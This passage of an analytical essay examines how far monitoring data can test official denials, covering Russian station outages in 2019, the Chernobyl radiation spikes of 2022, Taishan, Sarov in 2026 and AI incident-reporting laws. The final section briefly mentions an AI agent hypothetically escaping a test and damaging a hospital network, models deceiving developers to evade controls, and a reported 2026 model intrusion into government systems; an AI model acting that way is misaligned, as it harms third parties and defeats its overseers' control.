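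Two days later the CTBTO stopped receiving data from Dubna and Kirov, the two Russian radionuclide stations nearest the explosion. Two Siberian stations, Zalesovo and Bilibino, followed on 13 August, as The Moscow Times (2019) reported. Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, published a simulation of where the wind would have carried a plume. Its arrival times match three of the four outages closely:

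| Station | Silent from | Simulated arrival of the plume | Status on 20 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubna | 10 August | 10 August | no announcement |
| Kirov | 10 August | 11 August | no announcement |
| Zalesovo | 13 August | 13 August | no announcement |
| Bilibino | 13 August | outside the simulated area | transmitting again |

DW names Peleduy, in eastern Russia, as a fifth silent station. DW and *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) put the total number of Russian radionuclide stations at seven, while RFE/RL puts it at six.

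Russian officials told the CTBTO that the first two stations had "communication and network issues", according to The Fiji Times. The Kremlin said there was nothing to worry about (Reuters, *Kremlin says no cause for alarm after nuclear sensors go offline*, 2019). Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said instead that Russia sent the data voluntarily.

Ryabkov had a legal point. Article IV of the treaty requires members to provide data from their stations, but the treaty is not in force. The CTBTO could ask Russia for the missing data but could not compel it to send them.

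Zerbo later announced that Peleduy and Bilibino had resumed and were "backfilling", or sending the readings they had stored during the outage. The stored readings suggest that the samplers kept working while the connection was down. This would fit either a network fault or a decision to cut the connection and look at the results before anyone else did. Both stations are far to the east. On 20 August the CTBTO did not comment on the stations that were still silent. The three of these in the table all lay on the plume's simulated path.

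### Whether the silence was deliberate

A guest post on a specialist blog, Arms Control Wonk's *the Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019), treated the outages as a question of probability. A rough calculation shows the appeal of this approach. Suppose that each of seven stations is out of service one day in twenty, independently of the others. The chance that exactly four are out on a given day is:

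35 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95³ ≈ 0.00019

The chance is roughly 1 in 5,000, and including the rarer cases of five or more stations hardly changes it. If each station were out one day in ten, the chance would be about 1 in 370.

But the stations are not independent. One country operates them all, and they may share equipment, contractors or a data link, so a single fault could stop several at once. The calculation rules out separate breakdowns happening by coincidence, but not a common fault. The dates are better evidence against a common fault, because one broken link would normally stop all the stations at once, and these stopped in two groups three days apart.

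Michael Schöppner, a risk researcher in Vienna who works closely with the CTBTO, told DW that the pattern of silent stations could also indicate that someone had switched off those in the path of the air from Severodvinsk. But Bilibino went silent although no plume was due there, and DW does not list Norilsk as silent although the simulation showed the plume reaching it between 15 and 18 August.

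A particle station takes three days to produce a complete result, so nobody at Dubna could have had one from the plume when the data stopped on 10 August. If someone stopped the data deliberately, they must have been acting on what they knew about the explosion and the wind.

Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association thought Russia probably wanted to hide technical details of the missile engine it was developing. The state nuclear company, Rosatom, had said that the accident involved "isotope power sources", which produce heat without a chain reaction. Later in August, press reports said that samples from Severodvinsk contained strontium-91 and three other fission products, which would point to a reactor. A filter from the Dubna station might have shown whether the accident involved one.

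Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher in California, argued in Dawn's *Global network's nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast* (2019) that the network is too dense for one country to hide an event by withholding data. That holds for the explosion itself, which one seismic and three low-frequency sound stations recorded, but less so for the material released. In the simulation, the first station outside Russia to receive the plume was Ulaanbaatar in Mongolia, on 18 August. Strontium-91 has a half-life of about ten hours, so almost none would have been left ten days after the explosion.

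The more convincing explanation for the silence of the three stations on the plume's path is that Russia deliberately withheld their data, though the evidence is circumstantial. Withholding would show that Russia had something to hide, but not how much radioactivity had escaped, since it might hide even a harmless release to protect a weapons secret.

### The Chernobyl readings of February 2022

Russian troops occupied the zone around Chernobyl on 24 February 2022. At 20.40 that evening, high readings began to appear on the public map of Ecocentre, the Ukrainian state enterprise that monitors the zone. Ecocentre uses battery-powered Geiger-Müller probes called GammaTRACERs. Each normally sends a reading by radio once an hour to a base station in the town of Chernobyl, where a server processes and publishes it.

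The highest reading was 93,000 nSv/h, at a station on the power plant's grounds where the normal level was about 7,700. The largest relative rise was at Ladyzhychi, about 30 kilometres to the south-east, where readings reached 576 times their usual level. *Chornobyl radiation spikes are not due to military vehicles disturbing soil* (Wood, Beresford and colleagues, 2023) reports spikes at 39 of the 66 working detectors. Ruben Santamarta, a security researcher, found 63 spikes at 42 stations. He took three of his stations from a second website, which probably explains the higher station count.

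Ecocentre's director, Sergey Kireyev, attributed the radiation spike to heavy vehicles breaking up the topsoil and raising radioactive dust, in a statement translated in Forgotten Chernobyl's *Spike in radiation levels in Chernobyl explained*. Ukraine's nuclear regulator passed this explanation to the IAEA with readings from six stations, the highest 9,460 nSv/h. The IAEA judged these levels low and not dangerous to the public. According to Kim Zetter's *Radiation Spikes at Chernobyl* (Zero Day, 2023), the map had already shown more than 90,000 nSv/h when the IAEA issued its statement. The automatic feed from the zone to the IAEA had stopped on 24 February, so the IAEA depended on what the regulator chose to send.

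#### Why dust and leaks do not fit

Wood and colleagues calculated the largest rise in dose rate that dust could cause. They assumed that vehicles had lifted the top three centimetres of soil within 50 metres of a detector and kept it in the lowest two metres of air for an hour. Each cubic metre of air would have held 24 kilograms of soil, far more than in any dust storm. The dose rate would have risen to only 2.2 times normal, or three times if the detector stood on concrete. When they accounted for the gamma rays that the dust itself would absorb, they found no rise.

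The result is less surprising given that nearly all the gamma radiation in the zone comes from caesium-137 in the soil, which irradiates the detectors all the time. Lifting this caesium into the air removes a little shielding without increasing the amount of caesium.

A leak from the plant does not explain the spikes either. The wind never exceeded 6.4 kilometres per hour, so a leak would have taken almost five hours to travel 30 kilometres. Yet stations tens of kilometres apart showed spikes at the same minute, while detectors between them stayed normal. Caesium on the ground would also have kept readings high for years, but all 55 detectors that came back online between 28 February and 2 March showed normal levels.

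A team led by the Ukrainian regulator later surveyed some of the places where the spikes had appeared and found no new contamination. The regulator had originally accepted the dust explanation, but Reversemode's *Ukraine's nuclear regulator confirms Chernobyl's post-invasion radiation spikes had an 'abnormal origin'* (2024), a post on Santamarta's blog, quotes the team's paper as calling it "barely plausible".

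The power plant has its own network of ten detectors, run by a different state enterprise. These detectors recorded nothing unusual on 25 February, although some Ecocentre stations with spikes were very close by.

#### The argument that someone fabricated the data

Santamarta set out his case in Reversemode's *What Really Happened in Chernobyl During the Beginning of the Russian Invasion?* (2024), the web version of a paper he had presented the year before. He used readings that the Ukrainian site SaveEcoBot had copied from Ecocentre's map. All 63 spikes occurred at only 13 different times over about 14 hours. Nine stations, for example, showed a spike at exactly 22.20 on the first evening.

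Santamarta also argued that the stations did not report as they should have after the 2022 spikes. A GammaTRACER that exceeds its alarm level starts sending readings every few minutes instead of every hour. He found this pattern in records from November 2020, when technicians tested probes with a strong radiation source and one reached 124,000 nSv/h. In 2022, however, 18 of the 42 stations showed one high value and then nothing, and another 17 showed two high values with no readings in between. The map kept displaying the last value it had received, so a single false reading could stay on it for hours. Stations without spikes continued to send normal hourly readings that evening.

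Santamarta concluded that software on Ecocentre's server had probably inserted the high values and blocked the real ones, but he did not name a culprit. Zetter points out that Russia and Ukraine both had access and possible motives. Russia might have wanted to support its claim that Ukraine was building a dirty bomb, and Ukraine might have wanted to alarm the West or influence the soldiers' movements. She calls this speculation.

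Wood and colleagues suggested instead that military activity had disrupted the base station's radio reception, which would explain why the spikes formed no pattern on the map. They also noted that a station at Slavutych, which had a cable connection as a backup, showed no rise. Santamarta replied that the radio messages contain checksums, codes that reveal transmission errors, so interference should have destroyed messages rather than turned them into believable numbers. He also considered interference unlikely to produce such numbers at dozens of stations at a few shared times.

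His reply weakens the interference theory but does not prove intent. The shared times suggest that the fault was at the base station or the server, where all the data came together. A software failure there is still possible, though nobody has described one that would produce this pattern. The French institute IRSN suggested a technical malfunction at the time but could not give a coherent explanation of the readings.

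The evidence shows that the spikes appeared on the official map and that neither dust nor a leak caused them. Radiation levels are very unlikely to have risen anywhere near as much as the map showed. Fabrication is the most detailed explanation so far, but it has not been proven, and neither has the identity of anyone responsible.

#### The evidence that nobody secured

Each GammaTRACER keeps its last 12,800 readings in memory. Comparing those readings with the ones on the map would have shown whether the fault lay in the sensor or somewhere between the sensor and the map. At one reading an hour, the memory holds about 533 days of data, so the readings from February 2022 would have survived until roughly August 2023. Santamarta knows of no attempt to recover them.

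Some stations also had air filters, which workers normally collected weekly and tested in a laboratory. Workers apparently could not collect them during the occupation, and landmines made collection dangerous afterwards. Ukrainian officials say Russian soldiers took the server's hard drive. A deputy head of the agency responsible for the zone told Zetter that it would consider an investigation only after the war, and the IAEA did not answer her questions.

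The network recovered slowly after going offline again by 3 March 2022. In June, Interfax (2022) reported that an IAEA mission had discussed restoring the system and connecting it to the agency's IRMIS collection. In February 2023, 26 detectors began to provide readings again. In a 2026 interview with RBC-Ukraine, *Chornobyl catastrophe 40 years later*, Ecocentre's director said the network was being modernised.

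### Zaporizhzhia under occupation

Russian forces attacked the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in southern Ukraine on 4 March 2022, and a building on the site caught fire. A Ukrainian government source said radiation had risen there. Safecast (2022), a volunteer organisation that maps radiation, tried to check the claim while the government's monitoring network was offline. It found that a sensor about 15 kilometres from the plant, listed on the European Union's map, showed no change. The plant's own status page also showed normal levels until it went offline a few hours later.

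The occupation then cut the automatic link from the monitoring stations within 30 kilometres of the plant, and Ukrainian officials could no longer supply the stations' readings to IRMIS. IAEA staff stationed at the plant arranged for the data to reach IRMIS offline, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The readings now came through IAEA staff rather than the occupying side, but the detectors were still not independent, because they remained in Russian-controlled territory, and the IAEA reported restrictions on where its staff could go.

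The arrangement was still fragile in 2026. The IAEA said it had received information that an attack on 22 September had put a monitoring station near the Zaporizhzhia plant out of action, according to RIA Novosti's *МАГАТЭ получило данные о выходе из строя станции мониторинга радиации ЗАЭС* (2026). On 6 December the plant announced that radiation there was normal, according to RIA Novosti's *На ЗАЭС рассказали о радиационной обстановке на станции* (2026). Russia controlled both the plant that issued this statement and the state news agency that published it.

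A silent station in wartime Ukraine is much weaker evidence of a hidden release than the silent stations of 2019 were, because power cuts, shelling and broken internet connections can all silence a station when there is no release to hide. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reported in November that the plant had lost its external power and was relying on emergency generators for the 28th time since the invasion. People familiar with Ecocentre's network told Safecast that an overloaded government server probably caused the 2022 outage at Chernobyl.

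An outage is evidence of concealment only if it is more likely when a government is hiding something than when it is not. Several unexplained outages along a plume's path in peacetime Russia met that condition, but one more outage in a war zone where stations often fail hardly does. Regularly publishing every station's outages would make unusual ones much easier to recognise.

### Ways to limit a host's control

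#### Signed data

A digital signature can show whether someone has altered a reading. The station uses a secret key to calculate a code from each message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it. If someone changes a single digit of the reading, the check fails. The treaty stations sign their data this way, so a host that delays a reading cannot easily edit it before sending it on.

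A checksum, like those in the GammaTRACERs' radio messages, catches accidental errors but offers no such protection, because a forger who knows the format can calculate a correct one. Santamarta had already found similar weaknesses in other makers' equipment. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in Radiation Monitors Used in Nuclear Power Plants* describes design flaws that software updates could not easily correct in products from Ludlum, Mirion and Digi. In one attack he outlined, a false radio signal would simulate a radiation leak.

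Readings have to be signed at the sensor, because Ecocentre's server would have signed the false ones too. If each GammaTRACER probe had signed its own readings, anyone could have checked whether the 93,000 nSv/h reading came from the probe.

Even a signed reading proves only what the detector measured. A host could hold a radioactive source against a probe, or feed filtered air to a sampler, and the signature would still be valid. Filtered air would be detectable, however, because the sample would contain less natural lead-212 than outdoor air normally deposits.

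#### Other instruments and other territory

A second instrument under different management protects against both false readings and gaps. The plant's separate network at Chernobyl did this well. Wood and colleagues recommend combining wired and wireless detectors so that one fault or attack cannot disable both. The two systems should not share a server, or they can fail together.

A country that has an accident can't control monitoring stations in neighbouring countries, but if the country is large, the plume can stay over its territory for days before reaching them. Aircraft can shorten the wait. Sweden sent jets to sample the Chernobyl cloud in 1986, and US aircraft reportedly sampled the air in international airspace when Russia first tested its nuclear-powered missile on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. According to the University of Vienna page, Nyonoksa is much farther than Novaya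 Zemlya from the edge of Russian airspace in the direction the wind usually blows. A flight in international airspace would therefore have met an older, thinner plume, if any.

#### Citizen and non-governmental networks

Safecast had no real-time sensors in Ukraine when the invasion began, although it had seven about two kilometres from the damaged Fukushima Daiichi plant and seven more farther away. Volunteers had carried mobile detectors around the Chernobyl zone for several years. Their measurements recorded normal radiation levels along the roads for comparison, but could not show what happened on 24 February.

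The accuracy of such measurements depends on how long the detector counts, as it does for official probes. Safecast's usual portable detector counts about 33 pulses a minute at 100 nSv/h, around a third as many as a German probe, so one-minute readings vary by about 17 per cent. That is precise enough to show that a reading of hundreds of times the normal level is false, but not to confirm a slight rise.

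SaveEcoBot covers Ukraine much more widely, combining government stations with public sensors and commercial devices. It publishes all their data without verification and warns users not to rely on its map alone. Its Chernobyl data came from Ecocentre, so agreement between the two maps did not confirm the readings. But SaveEcoBot kept a copy of the data that Ecocentre could not alter, and both Wood's team and Santamarta needed that copy for their work.

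CRIIRAD, the French organisation that took soil samples near Mayak in 2017, has a laboratory and a few monitoring stations in south-eastern France, much too far away to check a local rise in radiation at Chernobyl. In 2022 it mainly contributed expertise. Bruno Chareyron, one of its scientists, publicly doubted the dust explanation and asked why the IAEA had mentioned only 9,460 nSv/h when the map showed much higher values.

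Outside groups can also make their own measurements once they gain access. Greenpeace worked with Ukrainian scientists at Chernobyl in July 2022 and found radiation levels at least three times the IAEA's estimate in areas where Russian troops had operated. Contamination in the zone varies greatly over short distances, so both teams could have measured correctly in different spots. Neither team investigated the February spikes.

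## Testing a denial: Taishan in 2021 and Sarov in December 2026

After most reported accidents at nuclear sites, the monitoring stations keep working and record nothing unusual. The country's government often cites these normal readings as proof that nothing escaped, and neighbouring governments publish their own to reassure residents. Such readings support a denial only to the extent that the stations would have shown something different if the denial were false.

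### What a null result proves

Suppose that, of 1,000 explosions at nuclear sites with equally little known about each, 50 caused a large release, 200 a small one and 750 none. Suppose also that gamma stations abroad would miss 2 per cent of the large releases and 95 per cent of the small ones. These figures are illustrative, but a high miss rate for small releases is realistic. The gamma networks missed the whole ruthenium cloud of 2017, which probably contained hundreds of terabecquerels.

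| What happened | Cases | Chance of normal readings | Cases with normal readings | Share of those cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large release | 50 | 2% | 1 | 0.1% |
| Small release | 200 | 95% | 190 | 20.2% |
| No release | 750 | 100% | 750 | 79.7% |

An observer who sees only normal readings knows that the explosion is one of the 941 cases in the fourth column. The probability of a large release has fallen from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent:

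(0.05 × 0.02) ÷ (0.05 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 1) ≈ 0.001

The probability of a small release has risen slightly, from 20 to 20.2 per cent, because the readings have ruled out nearly all the possible large releases but hardly any of the small ones. The readings are therefore strong evidence that there was no large release, but almost no evidence that nothing escaped.

Air samplers under the cloud's path would change the second result. If they missed only 10 per cent of the small releases, 20 of those cases would remain instead of 190, and the probability of a small release would drop to about 2.6 per cent.

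People rarely agree on the starting probability. Suppose one observer trusts the government and puts the chance of a release at 1 per cent, while another remembers earlier denials and puts it at 50 per cent. If the suspected release would have been large, normal readings reduce these figures to 0.02 and 2 per cent, so both observers now think it unlikely. If it would have been small, the figures fall only to 0.95 and 49 per cent, and the two disagree almost as much as before.

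### Fifty stations in the wrong wind

Normal readings from 50 stations are less than 50 times as convincing as a normal reading from one. The same wind determines whether the cloud reaches each station, so their chances of meeting it are not separate.

Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the wind carries a release away from every station in the network, and that a station under the cloud detects it half the time. A single station would miss the release with a probability of:

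0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85

For 50 stations, all of them under the cloud if it comes their way, the probability is:

0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5⁵⁰ ≈ 0.70

If the probability of a release was 20 per cent at the start, one normal reading lowers it to 17.5 per cent, and fifty lower it only to 14.9 per cent. Someone who treated the stations as independent would calculate the chance of fifty normal readings after a release as 0.85⁵⁰, or about 0.0003, and conclude that the probability of a release was below one in 10,000.

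Weather records can replace the 70 per cent with a much more certain figure. If they show that the air went elsewhere, the stations would have missed any release, and the probability stays at 20 per cent however many stations there are. If they show that the air passed over only five of the stations, normal readings from those five lower the probability to about 0.8 per cent. Readings taken before the cloud could have arrived also provide no evidence.

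A detector has to be almost next to a very small source to find it. In April 2026 a monitor at the Polish border crossing of Medyka detected a radioactive banknote that a traveller was carrying. Atlantic Council's *Radiological and nuclear threats are no longer hypothetical. Europe needs to respond* describes the case and calls EURDEP "nearly useless" against such threats.

### Taishan, June 2021

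The Taishan nuclear plant is on the coast of southern China, about 130 kilometres west of Hong Kong. The state company China General Nuclear (CGN) owns most of it, and the French utility EDF owns 30 per cent. EDF's subsidiary Framatome designed the reactors and helps maintain them.

On 14 June 2021 CNN reported that Framatome had written to the US Department of Energy about an "imminent radiological threat" at the plant. Framatome wanted permission to use American technical help, which US trade restrictions on CGN would otherwise have prevented. According to CNN, Framatome also accused the Chinese safety authority of raising the radiation limits outside the plant to keep the reactor running. EDF confirmed the same day that radioactive noble gases had built up in the cooling water of reactor 1. EDF had known of a possible fuel problem since October 2020.

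The plant's operator replied that radiation in and around the site was normal, and the Chinese foreign ministry said much the same the next day. The Hong Kong Observatory, which runs the city's gamma stations, also found normal levels.

On 16 June China's Ministry of Ecology and Environment, which oversees nuclear safety, gave a fuller account. It estimated that about five of the reactor's more than 60,000 fuel rods were damaged, under 0.01 per cent of the total, and said the design allowed for 0.25 per cent. It denied that anything had leaked into the environment or that it had raised any limit on radiation outside the plant. It said the limit it had reviewed was for noble gas in the cooling water.

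#### How both could be true

A fuel rod is a sealed metal tube filled with uranium pellets. If the tube cracks, xenon and krypton escape into the water around it. That water circulates in a closed system of thick steel pipes inside a concrete containment building. The operator removes the gas from the water and can store it while it decays. Xenon-133 has a half-life of a little over five days, so about a two-hundredth of it is left after 40 days.

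Several rods can therefore fail without any change in the radiation outside. In the arithmetic above, the chance of normal readings was 100 per cent if the fuel was intact, and also if it was damaged but the gas stayed in the pipes, so normal readings did not favour either possibility over the other. The plant's statement about its surroundings was compatible with everything the ministry admitted two days after the CNN report.

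#### Whether Hong Kong would have noticed a leak

A rough calculation suggests that Hong Kong's gamma stations would have missed a leak even if all the loose gas from five rods had escaped at once. At full power the reactor produces about 4,600 megawatts of heat, which takes about 1.4 × 10²⁰ fissions a second. About 6.7 per cent of fissions eventually yield an atom of xenon-133. Once production and decay are in balance, the core holds:

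(1.4 × 10²⁰) × 0.067 ≈ 9.4 × 10¹⁸ becquerels

A reactor of this design has 63,865 rods, so five of them hold about 740 TBq. Most of this stays trapped in the pellets. Safety analyses commonly assume that about 5 per cent collects in the free space inside the tube, which gives 37 TBq.

Suppose that all 37 TBq had escaped within an hour and drifted straight towards Hong Kong at 18 kilometres per hour. On arrival the cloud might have been 18 kilometres long, 15 wide and one deep, with a volume of 2.7 × 10¹¹ cubic metres. Each cubic metre would have contained about 140 becquerels. Xenon-133 emits only about a twelfth as much gamma energy per decay as caesium-137, so the dose rate would have risen by:

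140 × 0.15 ÷ 12 ≈ 1.7 nSv/h

This is hardly more than the random scatter in an hourly average from a German probe, and much less than the effect of a rain shower. The gas would also have left no trace to find later, because noble gases do not settle on the ground. A xenon sampler like those the test-ban treaty organisation uses would have been far better, since 140 becquerels per cubic metre is almost a million times its detection limit.

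The Hong Kong readings were still good evidence that no severe accident had sent a radioactive cloud over the city, which was what its residents most needed to know. They could not rule out a leak. Summer winds on that coast often blow inland, so a release might have missed Hong Kong.

The public learned of the damaged fuel because a company with access to the plant's measurements had asked another government for help. On 22 July, EDF said that under its rules in France it would have shut the reactor down, and on 30 July CGN shut it down. A later examination of the fuel found mechanical wear in parts of the assemblies that hold the rods. The reactor restarted in August 2022.

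### Sarov, December 2026

On the evening of 3 December 2026, an explosion killed five workers at the Russian Federal Nuclear Center in Sarov, a closed city about 350 kilometres east of Moscow. The centre designed the first Soviet atomic bombs and is still Russia's main nuclear weapons laboratory.

Its first statement mentioned only an emergency with serious consequences during scheduled work. On Friday it said a gunpowder charge had gone off by itself in an experimental workshop that makes conventional munitions, according to Associated Press' *Blast at Russia’s main nuclear arms research center kills 5* (2026). The Emergencies Ministry said the fire had not reached any area with fissile material. Rosatom, which runs the centre, told the state broadcaster Vesti (2026) there were no radiation consequences.

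The IAEA asked Russia for details, and Russia replied that the accident had happened during "experimental work involving nonnuclear explosives". This differs slightly from the description of a powder charge in a munitions workshop, but both may refer to the same event because the workshop was an experimental one. The reports also differ on a second assurance. The Associated Press reported it as meaning that the accident had no external impact, whereas The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia tells IAEA Sarov nuclear center blast occurred during ‘explosives experiment’* (2026) interpreted it as meaning that nobody outside had caused the accident. Only the Associated Press version would be relevant to whether there was a release.

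Russia's record gives outsiders reason to start with a higher probability of concealment. The New Voice of Ukraine cites the 2017 ruthenium release and the 2019 Nyonoksa explosion, after which the authorities waited several days before urging local people to leave. But that record is not evidence that radioactive material was present in this workshop, and the official explanation is ordinary, since explosives alone can kill five people.

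#### Readings from inside Russia

A public health centre in Sarov posted a radiation level of 0.11 microsieverts per hour, or 110 nSv/h, for both Friday and Saturday. Teige notes that the centre did not say where or when it took the measurement. Russia's regional monitoring service also reported normal levels.

If the figure is accurate and was measured near the workshop or downwind of it, it is better evidence than any measurement from abroad. A gamma probe a few kilometres away can detect a release too small to detect in Finland. But the health centre belongs to a federal agency, so it is not independent of the government whose account it supports.

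The word "normal" also covers a wide range. In its report on the Emergencies Ministry's statement, Kommersant (2026) gives the normal range as 0.05 to 0.3 microsieverts per hour, so a level of 0.11 could almost triple and still count as normal. Readings from one named station, beginning before the explosion, would show a rise of that size immediately.

#### Readings from abroad

Teraz.sk's *ÚJD nezaznamenal zvýšenú radiáciu v súvislosti s incidentom v Rusku* (2026) reported that Slovakia's nuclear regulator consulted both EURDEP and IRMIS and found no rise in radiation. Neither network had a station in Sarov. Russia has supplied data to EURDEP since 2003, so the nearest stations whose data the regulator could see may well have been Russian. If so, this foreign check relied partly on data from Russia, the state whose denial was being tested.

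Other governments mainly addressed the safety of their own residents:

| Country | What its authority said by 5 December |
|---|---|
| Poland | Radiation in the country was normal |
| Czech Republic | No danger to residents and no unusual readings linked to the blast |
| Finland | Readings at home were normal, with no sign that radioactive material had escaped the centre |
| Norway | No change in the Norwegian or European networks, and no rise expected |

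The Polish statement, in Money.pl's *Incydent w rosyjskim centrum atomowym. Polska agencja wydała komunikat* (2026), appeared less than a day after the explosion. Poland is about 1,300 kilometres from Sarov, so a cloud would have had to travel straight there at more than 50 kilometres per hour to arrive by then. Novinky's *Úřad pro jadernou bezpečnost* (2026) reported that the Czech regulator, which is even farther away, would continue to watch the situation.

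The wind was in any case not blowing towards Ukraine. On Friday morning, Ukraine's State Scientific and Technical Center for Nuclear and Radiation Safety forecast that air from Sarov would move towards northern Russia for the first day and would not reach Ukraine within 96 hours. The center combined an American global weather forecast with one model for the air's path and another for the cloud's arrival time (KP.UA, 2026).

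Readings in Poland, Slovakia and the Czech Republic on 4 and 5 December were therefore almost certain to be normal whether or not anything had escaped. Finland is closer, about 1,000 kilometres from Sarov at its nearest point, but air moving north from Sarov could pass to the east of it. If an observer had put the chance of a release at 10 per cent, and the foreign gamma stations had a 98 per cent chance of missing it by Saturday, normal readings would lower the observer's estimate only to 9.8 per cent.

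The main gap was the lack of measurements from Russia. Kjetil Longva, the Norwegian authority's head of nuclear emergency preparedness, said that Russia had not shared any from the area, according to Teige (2026), in *Workers Killed at Russia's Sarov Nuclear Center*. Germany called on Russia to publish any information that mattered for public safety, but the notification convention did not clearly oblige Russia to do so.

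#### Air-filter results still to come

Air filters could have added very little by 6 December. A treaty station needs three days to collect and process a particle sample, so a station that began collecting on the morning of 4 December would have a complete spectrum around the 7th. The two Russian treaty stations nearest to Sarov are Dubna, about 400 kilometres to the north-west, and Kirov, nearly 600 kilometres to the north-east. A narrow cloud moving due north could pass between them.

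Air that continued north might reach the treaty station on the Norwegian island of Spitsbergen. The journey would take four or five days at 25 kilometres per hour, and the result would follow around 11 December. The Ukrainian forecast included light rain or snow along the path on the 6th and 7th, which would bring part of any radioactive release down onto Russian soil, leaving less in the air.

Many European laboratories were due to change their weekly filters on Monday 7 December. Those filters had been collecting since 30 November, so about half of their air predated the explosion. The next filters, due to be changed on 14 December, cover the period when a cloud that first went north is more likely to turn towards Europe. The environmental agency of Piedmont, in northern Italy, planned to keep its monitors at higher sensitivity for several days. For a source more than 2,500 kilometres away,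 that works better than a single check on the day after the explosion.

Fresh iodine or caesium on several filters would contradict the Russian account if wind data traced it back to Sarov. Plutonium would take longer to find, because laboratories usually have to separate it chemically before measuring it. Clean filters would be evidence against a release only if air from Sarov had passed over them. Even then, they could not show whether the workers had been making ammunition or testing explosives for a nuclear weapon, because neither activity necessarily releases anything radioactive.

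The Dubna and Kirov stations both stopped transmitting after the Nyonoksa explosion. Governments with access to the treaty data don't have to wait for a filter result to check whether the two stations are transmitting now.

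## AI incident reporting and its reliance on the reporter's own account, 2023 to 2026

After the Sarov explosion, other governments could compare Russia's statement with radiation readings, although most of the detectors were too far away to help. A government that learns of an AI incident in another country often has only a statement to rely on. Since 2023, lawmakers have required developers, the companies that train AI models, to report some incidents. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other. These arrangements depend mostly on the account of whoever reports the incident.

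### From the developer to a foreign government

Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on computers with little supervision, leaves a test environment and damages a hospital's network in another country. The hospital's government will hear of it officially only if the developer notices what happened, decides that the law covers it and tells its own government, and that government then decides to tell the hospital's government.

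Facts can go missing before anyone writes a report. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. If the harm is spread thinly over many users, the developer may never see it. When the developer does see a problem, it usually decides for itself whether the problem meets the legal definition of an incident. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites the term "detection asymmetry" for this situation, in which developers can see the safety problems and also have discretion over whether to escalate them.

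More information can be lost after an incident is reported. An authority may keep the report confidential, and a notice sent abroad may leave out the cause, the name of the model or the number of systems affected.

A radiation detector abroad bypasses this chain because it measures the release itself. Its reading can contradict the final statement no matter where in the chain the facts were lost, though it cannot show who was responsible. A check on AI incidents would need similar evidence from the event, such as the hospital's own network records. Comparing a government's notice with the developer's report would test only whether the government passed the report on accurately, because any error by the developer would appear in both documents.

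### Who must report what, and when

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has two main reporting duties. Article 73 covers AI systems used in ways the Act classes as high-risk, and these reports go to national authorities. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, whose developers report to the European Commission's AI Office. A 2026 amendment lets some companies covered by Article 73 report directly to the AI Office as well.

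California's law, known as SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or to another appropriate authority if lives are in immediate danger. The deadlines, as Sidhu and colleagues and Schwab and colleagues give them, are:

| Rule | Event | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
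| AI Act, Article 73 | Death | 10 days |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Other serious incident | 15 days |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" |
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Other critical safety incident | 15 days |

Article 55 sets no deadline in days, so it is hard to say when a developer has broken it. The EU's voluntary code of practice adds fixed, staged deadlines.

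The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the reporting deadlines, because an event outside the definition never has to be reported. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that has directly or indirectly led to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment, so a near miss does not qualify.

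California's list also has four items:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

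The last item can cover an event that harmed nobody. But it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, and several incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 happened during tests. A model that entered a foreign government's computers without permission would normally fall outside the whole list if it hurt nobody and did not deceive its developer. One such intrusion occurred in June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

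New York's RAISE Act will add a similar duty in 2027. The final version adopts California's definition, while an earlier version tied reporting to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

China has required companies that offer generative AI to report "illegal content" to the government since August 2023. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts this as an incident reporting duty. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) evidently does not, since it found no AI-specific reporting duty outside the EU, California and New York as of May 2026. The papers disagree partly about what counts as an incident. A rule about illegal content mainly concerns what a model produces and may not cover an agent that damages someone's computers.

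None of these duties ensures that another government learns of an incident. According to Mengesha and colleagues, nobody in the EU has a mandate to combine or publish the reports, and neither US state law requires public disclosure. They also list no US federal reporting duty. The US government could therefore be responsible for warning China about an incident that the developer had reported only to California.

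An American company that offers its most capable model in Europe may have to report the same incident to both EU and California authorities. Comparing the two reports could expose a contradiction, but agreement between them would be weak evidence that they are accurate, because the same company wrote both.

### The study of twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues examined 101 laws, codes, strategies and bills from twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China. They checked whether each reporting rule specified who receives the report, what triggers it, how soon it is due and what happens if nobody sends it. Only 27 provisions imposed or recommended reporting, and 19 of those stated no consequence for failing to report. Three provisions had both a deadline and a consequence. Two were European, and the third covers AI used in Brazil's courts. Outside the EU,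 they found no binding requirement for companies that provide AI models to report serious incidents.

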